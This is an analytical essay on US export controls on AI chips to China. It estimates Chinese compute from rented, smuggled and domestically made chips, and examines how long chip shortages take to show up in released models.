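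The rule first affected new capacity. Kok and colleagues report that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was going to serve ByteDance. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro had told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, by SemiAnalysis's count, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule.

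These reports probably overstate the loss to Chinese developers. The halted servers include some for customers with no connection to China, whose orders now need licences only because of their location. Delayed contracts may also go ahead once the seller has a licence.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access to advanced computing power could slow development of a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Executives seldom volunteer bad news about their own growth, so these statements deserve more weight than Lau's reassurances about Tencent's stockpile in 2023. But both concern future plans, and neither company said how much compute it had lost.

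On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry objected to the rule as interference in normal trade. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes analysts who play down the loss of the H200. One calls inference the H200's main strength and argues that Chinese chips can already do much of that work. The analyst may be right about inference, but leaves out that the H200 is also far better for training than anything Nvidia could legally sell to China between October 2023 and December 2025. Another analyst accepts that the performance gap between the best Chinese and US models could last for quite some time, and points to the cost of large training clusters.

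SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run more of their inference abroad. That would require more good chips inside China, and the quickest source would be the H200s in Hong Kong, if Beijing let them in. The US government might soon close that option. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said at the end of November that the government would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

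## Overseas data centres, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips

Legal purchases of foreign chips provide only a small part of the computing power that Chinese AI companies use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all. Sales that US rules allowed account for 16% of them:

| Source | H100-equivalents (median) | Range |
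| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The legal total is the most reliable because it comes largely from the sellers' accounts. It includes about 237,500 A800s and H800s, less than a third of the 790,000 that CSIS counted.

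Renting overseas data centres, smuggling chips and using Chinese-made chips did little to weaken the 2022 controls, because Chinese companies could still buy the H800. All three became important after October 2023.

### Rented chips

Renting was legal until BIS's rule of November 2026 because the earlier controls restricted where chips could go but not who could use them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that BIS could have acted earlier by attaching conditions to chip export licences. It suggests that officials held back because they did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat to national security.

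No cloud company publishes how much computing power it rents to Chinese customers, so ChinaTalk estimated the total. It gave each known project, most of them in South-East Asia, a range of possible sizes, then added ranges for data centres elsewhere and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A Monte Carlo simulation drew values from these ranges at random many times to produce a distribution of totals. The biggest unknown was the size of a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

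King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of the range is all the compute available to rent. To estimate it, King took the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted the chips sold to China, those owned by companies that rent none out, and those set aside for the leading US developers. The bottom is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that total.

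Sigrid Wang estimates that renting provides roughly 30% of Chinese companies' computing power, a little less than the 36% implied by ChinaTalk's numbers or the roughly 38% implied by King's lower figure. Timing alone may explain the difference, since Wang's estimate is from November 2026 and ChinaTalk's numbers cover chips sold up to about the end of 2025. If the rented total had stayed the same while Huawei added the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, the rented share would have fallen to 28%.

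Before the new rule, the rented total looked likely to grow quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, puts it at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is now a projection of what would have happened without the rule, unless BIS grants many licences.

Rented chips are well suited to large training runs. The chips exchange data constantly during a run, but they can all be in the same building in Johor. The developer in China only has to send the training data and instructions and collect the finished parameters. Distance would be a serious problem only if the developer split one run between sites. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre probably rules out large-scale training, but a reader disputes this in a comment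 under the article and seems to be right. The reader suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

Chinese companies' actions also count against ChinaTalk's view. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in South-East Asia. The data centres there have newer chips than Nvidia could legally sell in China. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 146,000 H100s for 100 days. That is a seventh of ChinaTalk's total for rented chips, though they would all need to be in one place.

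Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, alleged in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to an AFP article carried by China Money Network. The article doesn't include a reply from Moonshot. It also doesn't give the number of chips or state whether Moonshot rented them, which would have been legal at the time. The claim is believable, given what other Chinese developers were doing, but it is too vague to help estimate the compute behind any particular model.

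### Smuggling in 2024 and 2025

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It compares this with earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, and by ChinaTalk:

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
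| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The earlier estimates are slightly inconsistent because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate for 2024 as one H100, while Epoch AI converted that estimate at a lower rate to allow for older A100s. Epoch AI's own figures are higher partly because it assumes smugglers handled more of the newest chips.

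Epoch AI estimated total smuggled compute in two ways. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sold, which gave 700,000.

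Two cases make up almost 90% of the list. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. In the indictment, they explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 newer chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, but they may not all be in China.

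C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. It says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it examined only six months of government records.

The estimated total depends most on the share of smuggling that gets detected, and there is little evidence for that share. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allows anything from 10% to 80%. The estimates agree with each other, but this is weaker evidence than if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI's second method uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

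Even so, smuggling offset much of what the controls blocked. The 2023 rule cut off $4 billion of orders, equal to about 130,000 H100s, and smugglers brought in roughly as much the following year. In 2025, the H20s that Nvidia could not deliver also equalled about 130,000 H100s in training speed, and smugglers brought in two to four times as much, if the median estimates are right. Chinese companies would have ordered far more than this without the controls, so smuggling made up for the cancelled orders but not for everything they would have bought.

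It is less clear how much of this hardware a developer could use for one training run. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time. ChinaTalk says Nvidia would not repair a cluster of smuggled chips, which is a problem because chips often fail in long training runs. But a scheme on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case could supply a large cluster.

The best-known allegation about a particular model concerns DeepSeek. According to AFP, The Information reported in December 2025 that the company had built its new model with thousands of smuggled chips. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it. Smuggling a few thousand chips no longer seems far-fetched, because many more cases have been documented since then, but those cases don't prove that DeepSeek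 had smuggled chips.

Jensen Huang also told Congress in early December 2026 that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on his testimony, contrasts this with the $10 billion of restricted chips that it says Chinese companies and the Chinese military have. At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 560,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Huang's statement could still be true, since customers can divert chips without Nvidia breaking the law.

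### Testing the figure of 1.5 gigawatts

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a higher estimate, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. How much computing speed that represents depends on the chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts and a B200, a newer Nvidia chip about 2.5 times as fast, up to 1,000. If the servers, network and cooling double those figures, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 1.1 million H100s, or for 750,000 B200s equal to 1.9 million H100s. The upper figure is above Epoch AI's interval, but SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of 2026.

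The published evidence comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. China lists goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's records. The gap therefore shows that many servers take an indirect route, but not what kind they are, because the customs code also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

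Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to prices. Dividing value by units for Indonesia and Malaysia gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000, a price they say only one type of chip reaches. No single chip costs that much, so the unit must be a server, but their argument still holds. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000, so eight of them in one server cost about $320,000 before any other parts. If ordinary servers cost $10,000 and AI servers $500,000, four out of five would have to be AI servers for the average to reach $400,000.

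Some of those AI servers may have been legal, since the average price jumped in 2026, when Nvidia began delivering licensed H200s to China. But the licensed chips can't explain most of the trade, because Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of those sales and the chips had to pass through the United States first.

The bigger problem is that the trade identified for 2026 is too small to account for the claimed total. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year, and say that much of it, but not all, went directly into China. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. If those were all B200s, they would equal 550,000 H100s and use about 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the claimed total. The rest must date from earlier years or be based on SemiAnalysis's private data. The firm believes that re-exports from the United States are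 the largest single source of these chips, but offers the details only to paying clients.

An analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a smaller gap in the same kind of data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though legal sales through a third country could also produce a gap. The trade data make smuggling worth billions of dollars a year very likely, but they don't establish the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

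### Foreign parts in Huawei's chips

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power in ChinaTalk's total for chips designed in China. Many of these chips contain foreign parts that the controls were supposed to block. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies, together equivalent to about 1 million H100s, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company.

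That conversion is reasonable. The Ascend 910B has one die and reaches 38% of the H100's 16-bit speed, so 3 million of them would equal 1.1 million H100s before any losses in assembly. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give a lower count of over 2 million dies, or about 760,000 H100s. Both figures exceed the 460,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies bought legally from abroad. RAND wrote that the dies far outnumbered even the highest estimates of smuggled chips, but later smuggling estimates are of a similar size to the die counts.

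The domestic total already includes the dies, so adding them separately would count them twice. ChinaTalk's figure includes 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. The 910C has two dies, so together these chips needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have supplied all of them, although SMIC certainly made some. The first large supply of "Chinese" AI chips is therefore weak evidence of how many China could make on its own.

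Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most of that was Korean. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks in late 2024, before the export restrictions on HBM took effect. Since a 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks, that was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Here is its estimate of what Huawei will make that year, with the last column calculated from each chip's speed:

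| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Only about a seventh of Huawei's output uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory speculative because it infers the amount from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

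IFP estimates that Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, according to Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute. At 16-bit speed, that is roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. The difference matters for China's supply but hardly changes the comparison with the United States, where IFP expects output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents.

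### Huawei's plans to 2030

The Ascend 950 has about half the H100's 8-bit speed, four years after Nvidia began shipping the H100. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations. Epoch AI thinks most of that gain will have to come from putting more silicon into each chip, because SMIC can't make transistors much smaller without the lithography machines that the export controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

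If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and in an optimistic scenario Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on yields and factory plans that could change, but even fairly large errors would not close the gap.

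Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its current systems links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and Huawei plans a system that links 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, data between distant chips must pass through shared connections that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows training.

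### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site grew quickly:

| Date | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
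| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Epoch AI used satellite images to see which buildings were finished and whether their cooling fans were turning. The estimate of how many chips are inside is less certain because it relies on company statements and a reported figure that about 76% of racks in the area are in use.

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the Horinger site has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

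Horinger is nevertheless large relative to known Chinese training runs. At 30% utilisation, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is about 20 times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two-fifths of Grok 4's training compute. No Chinese developer is known to have done a training run close to this size on Huawei chips. The site probably serves many customers, and a single run would have to keep more than 100,000 chips working together across several separate buildings.

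### Models trained on Chinese chips

Until recently, very few developers trained on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% used Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Each training run that Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025 used only a few thousand chips.

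DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek's V4 is harder to classify. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, notes that Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei's announcement did not specify which stage. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its post-training. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

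The strongest case is LongCat 2.0, a model from the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. LongCat uses about 48 billion active parameters and had more than 35 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about as much training compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used, so a Chinese developer has completed a run of that size without Nvidia chips. It is a fiftieth of what Grok 4 used, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably also used more.

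Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than the H800's 80 GB. That rules out the 910C and the 950, which have more, and makes the 910B likely. Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for an earlier run on about 6,000 chips, and allows for time lost to failures. On these assumptions, the run would have taken 1.7 million chip-days, or about a month on 50,000 chips. This agrees with Meituan's account and is good evidence that it is accurate. Meituan has not disclosed the utilisation it achieved or how often the chips failed, so it remains uncertain how much using them slowed training.

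Fifty thousand Ascend 910Bs are only as fast as about 19,000 H100s, so the largest known run on Chinese chips used about 2% of ChinaTalk's domestic total. Newer Chinese chips would help, but they would still be slower than Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model like Kimi K3 in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and failures. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could do it in about five days. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

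### How much of it could go into one run

A large training run needs tens of thousands of compatible chips on one fast network, reserved for weeks or months. A developer can't easily reach that number by combining Huawei's chips with those of Cambricon or Alibaba, because the chips use different software, number formats and connections. But it can use other companies' chips for experiments and inference, which leaves more of the best chips for training.

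By that standard, the chips rented abroad were the most useful source until November 2026, and the new rule has put them most at risk. In this table, the smuggling figures are the chips added each year, while the rented figures are totals in use, so the rows should not be added together:

| Source and period | H100-equivalents | Estimate from | Usable for one large run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
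| Rented, early 2026 | 670,000–1,026,000 | King; ChinaTalk | Yes, at the largest sites |
| Rented, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | ServerNews | Only with licences |
| Smuggled, 2024 | 103,000–159,000 | CNAS; Epoch AI | Probably a small part |
| Smuggled, 2025 | 312,000–480,000 | ChinaTalk; Epoch AI | Partly, if large shipments stayed together |
| Smuggled, 2026 | Up to 550,000 visible in trade data | Nanos and colleagues, converted | Unknown |
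| Huawei chips, 2024–2025 | 701,000 | ChinaTalk | Yes, shown for about 19,000 |
| Other Chinese chips, to 2025 | 203,000 | ChinaTalk | Mostly not, because they are incompatible |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI | Possibly, but not yet shown for the 950 |

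## From chip delivery to model release

An export rule can't affect the models that come out in the following months, because developers trained those models on chips they already had. Examples with known dates suggest that a large model comes out roughly nine to 21 months after the first sale of the chip it was trained on, and a stockpile can delay the effects of a shortage further. On that basis, the effects of the October 2023 rule should have first appeared in models released between July 2024 and January 2026.

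### The stages of the delay

| Stage | Approximate length |
| --- | --- |
| Delivery | Weeks to more than a year |
| Building or extending a cluster | About three months at a site that already has power |
| Experiments | 9 to 16 months, overlapping with other work |
| Final run | One to three months |
| Post-training and release | Probably two to four months |

Delivery times vary most. Chinese internet companies ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips in the summer of 2023, but most of the order was not due until 2024. Installation can be quicker. Huawei's Horinger site grew from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents between May and August 2026. Developers that must wait for a new building or a grid connection will take longer.

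The figure for experiments is a rough calculation from how companies divide their compute. Denain and Wu put the final runs' share of research compute at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. If a company did all its research on one cluster and its final run took two months, its research would take about 9 months in total at MiniMax's share and 16 at Z.ai's. These figures are probably too high, because experiments also run on other chips and serve more than one model. But Cunningham also concludes that a laboratory needs priority access to a large cluster for many months, not only for the final run.

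Denain and Wu assumed a delay of one quarter between spending and release but did not measure it. That delay seems about right for the final training run but too short for the experiments.

Post-training used to be a minor step. DeepSeek-V3's took 5,000 chip-hours, less than three hours on the full cluster. Post-training now takes longer, and companies can use it to release new models without a new pre-training run. Cunningham notes that DeepSeek's V4-Flash update of July 2026 had the same size and architecture as the April version and that its gains came from further post-training. A model can therefore be released long after the pre-training that used most of its compute.

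DeepSeek took at least two months to release V4 after training it. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted a US official on 23 February as saying that DeepSeek had trained the model and might release it the following week. According to Fortune (2026), the preview came out on 24 April. Firstpost reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chip suppliers several weeks to tune their software for the model, which may explain part of the wait.

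### How long a final run can last

In Epoch AI's study of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI also calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because the developer would get a better model by starting later with better chips and algorithms.

A simple version of this argument gives the same number. Suppose that a run must end on a fixed date, lasts L years and uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work done is proportional to:

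L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's figures are a threefold improvement a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips, so:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

A developer that can't buy better chips has less to gain by waiting to start a training run. If only the algorithms are improving, the best length for a run is 1 / ln 3 years, or about 11 months. The export controls give Chinese developers a reason to train for longer than their US competitors. Extending V3's 54-day run to 11 months would have given DeepSeek six times the compute from the same chips.

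There is little sign that Chinese developers are training for longer to make up for the chip shortage. Cunningham estimates that training Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took only about a month. If Chinese developers did start training for longer, the shortage would at first delay their releases rather than make their models smaller.

### Models trained on the H800

DeepSeek released V3, which it trained on H800s, in December 2024, 14 months after Nvidia had to stop selling the chip to China. Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed in July 2025, 21 months after the ban. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot states that it trained the model on a cluster of H800s, though it gives neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. It does give the 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

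6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is slightly less than V3 needed. At 35% utilisation, the run would have taken 2.4 million chip-hours, or about 50 days on a cluster the size of DeepSeek's. Moonshot designed its software to work on any multiple of 32 eight-chip servers, because the resources available for training often change.

Moonshot disclosed that it trained Kimi K2.5 on H800s. It released the model in January 2026, 27 months after the October 2023 controls banned sales of the chip to China.

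These intervals measure how long Chinese developers could keep using old chips, not how long a model takes to develop. Development time is better measured from the date a chip went on sale. V3 came out 21 months after Nvidia announced the H800, but DeepSeek may have received its chips well after the announcement, so 21 months is an upper limit for that model. Tencent released Hunyuan-Large nine months after Nvidia began taking orders for the H20. That is the shortest interval among these models, but it counts only if Tencent pre-trained the model on H20s.

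### The switch to Blackwell

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, which includes the H100. Blackwell chips include the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, none of which Nvidia has been able to sell to China without a licence. The best evidence that Chinese developers use Blackwell chips comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026.

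A model's parameters start as random numbers, which depend on a starting value called a seed and on the layout of the chip that generates them. Faint traces of these numbers survive training. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduce the traces in published models. The method identified the hardware correctly for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. In a search of that size, chance would produce a best match of about 8 sigma (a measure of distance from random variation). The strongest matches for the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

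| Developer | Last model matching Hopper | First model matching Blackwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4, April 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |

Moonshot also released a coding model, Kimi K2.7-Code, six weeks before K3. Most of its parameters date from the Hopper era, and a small part matches Blackwell. A Chinese company was thus still releasing models based on Hopper-era pre-training more than two and a half years after the H800 ban.

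The fingerprint shows which chip created a model's initial parameters, but the developer could in principle have trained the model on different chips. V4's fingerprint matches the US official's statement that DeepSeek trained it on Blackwell. Training on Blackwell is compatible with the reports that some of the training ran on Huawei chips. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei claimed only part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and that part may have been post-training. Blackwell is the most likely hardware for V4's pre-training, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

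DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips may have delayed V4, which appeared 16 months after V3. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models* attributes the failure to unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. If the failed attempt accounted for several of those months, the controls caused a delay that would not show up in a FLOP count.

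The only US model with comparable evidence is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and its fingerprint matches. The model was out by early June 2026, since SemiAnalysis was comparing it with Chinese models about six weeks after V4's release. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's success reinforces the case for export controls*, in early 2025 Nvidia had only recently begun filling Blackwell orders and had put most of them off until late that year. Nemotron was therefore released up to about 17 months after the first deliveries, and V4 up to about 15 months after.

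The leading US companies may still have got the new chips earlier than DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their models' parameters, so nobody can check their models in this way, and they may have used Blackwell well before Nvidia did. The Chinese runs were also small. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips and Kimi K3 2,000 to 3,000, assuming runs of two to three months. A company can obtain and install that many much faster than the 100,000 or more it would need for a run at the US frontier.

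Other Chinese companies have not visibly switched. The newest models from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu that Unemployment Labs could analyze still match Nvidia's Hopper chips. These companies may be using old H800s, but the H100 and H200 leave the same fingerprint, so they could equally have rented newer chips, smuggled them or bought them under an export license.

### A window for each round

These intervals give a rough window in which the effect of each round of controls should first appear. The window opens nine months after deliveries stop, when a fast developer would have released a model trained on the undelivered chips.

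Stockpiles can delay the point at which a chip shortage shows in released models. By the earlier calculation, a company with six times the chips its present run needs can keep its runs growing for 14 months at the pace of the leaders outside China, or 20 months at the slower Chinese pace. The first run to fall short then takes another four to seven months to finish and release, so the shortage should show after 27 months at most. If the company also uses half its chips to serve customers, the stockpile lasts about eight months, and the shortage should show after 12 to 15 months.

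| Measure | Supply stopped | Effect could first appear | Effect should have appeared by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 and H100 ban | 26 August 2022 | May 2023 | November 2024 |
| A800 and H800 ban | 23 October 2023 | July 2024 | January 2026 |
| H20 licence requirement | 9 April 2025 | January 2026 | July 2027 |
| Remote-access rule | November 2026 to February 2027 | June 2027 | August 2028 |

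The 2022 ban may have had no effect. Nvidia announced the A800 within three months of the ban and the H800 four months later, so the shortage was brief. The 2023 rule could also have caused any widening of the gap after July 2024.

For the H20, the window is probably less informative than for the H800, because Chinese companies wanted the H20 mainly for inference.

The remote-access rule has a different window because a customer can't stockpile rented chips. If a data centre stops renting to a Chinese developer at the 17 February 2027 deadline, a training run planned for that month doesn't happen, and the model it would have produced is missing four to seven months later. Operators who stop earlier would bring the effect forward. The effect of new capacity never arriving should show nine to 21 months after November 2026. Chinese models trained on the H200s that Nvidia delivered in the late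 summer and autumn of 2026 should start to appear at about the same time and would reduce the gap, making the rule's effect harder to measure.

All these dates could easily be off by several months. They come from a handful of models, mostly trained on a few thousand chips, and clusters for larger runs take longer to build. A developer willing to train for most of a year could also delay the effect of a shortage by about another year.

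### The argument that the controls needed more time

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be accelerating China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

Supporters of the controls replied that it was too early to judge them. Heim and Huang wrote that same month that the controls "haven't yet had time to bite". They dated the real restrictions from October 2023, because the H800 had been about as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. In their view, China was still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while US companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. They expected the controls to be tested when China needed to upgrade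 or expand its data centres.

In February, RAND added that controls impose constraints that build up over time, not absolute barriers. The Foundation for American Innovation gave another reason for a lag. The threshold stays fixed while new generations of chips take two to three years to develop and ship, so China misses out on more performance with each generation. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the RAND commentary, so the argument has less independent support than it may appear to have.

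In January 2025, only 15 months had passed since the H800 ban, so a developer could still produce a model like DeepSeek-V3 with chips it already had.

An argument about lag can fit any result, because Chinese training runs that fall behind can be taken as evidence that the controls work, and runs that keep up as a sign that the controls need more time. None of these authors gave a date by which the effect had to appear. In the spring of 2025, RAND wrote only that the controls "may eventually bite harder". It also argued that controls affect a whole AI industry more than any individual training run. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument harder to disprove, because even a permanently unchanged gap between the largest runs would not count against the controls.

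Heim and Huang came closest to a testable claim when they wrote that the controls would significantly affect Chinese frontier models if the next generation needed 100,000 chips for training. That many H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 passed that level later in 2025. Their condition has therefore been met, and given the window above, the H800 ban should have shown its effect by January 2026. If it didn't, supporters of the controls can still blame smuggling or rented chips, but not the lag between chip delivery and model release.

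*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the opposite objection that a slow policy may come too late to matter if advanced AI arrives soon. An addendum, written after a discussion in the comments, says however that export controls on chips, as opposed to policies on chip production, probably would matter.

### A prediction that could fail

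The forecasts made since the November 2026 rule are not much easier to test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. But Chinese models have trailed US models by seven months on average since 2023, and at times by 14, so a nine-month lag would not be unusual. The forecast is also about what the models can do, which depends on much more than compute.

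A useful prediction names the measure, the size of the change and the date. For example, a supporter of the remote-access rule could predict that the ratio of training compute between leading US and Chinese models will be at least twice as high for models released from September 2027 to August 2028 as for those released in the year before the rule. If it isn't, the rule did not have the predicted effect on training.

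The change has to be large enough to measure. The ratio between two of Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be off by a factor of 5, so a single pair of models can't reliably show a doubling. With ten pairs in each period and independent errors, the uncertainty in the change falls to about a factor of 2, and a doubling is just detectable. Many US estimates are less certain than the "confident" ones, so a supporter would do better to predict a larger change or wait for more models.

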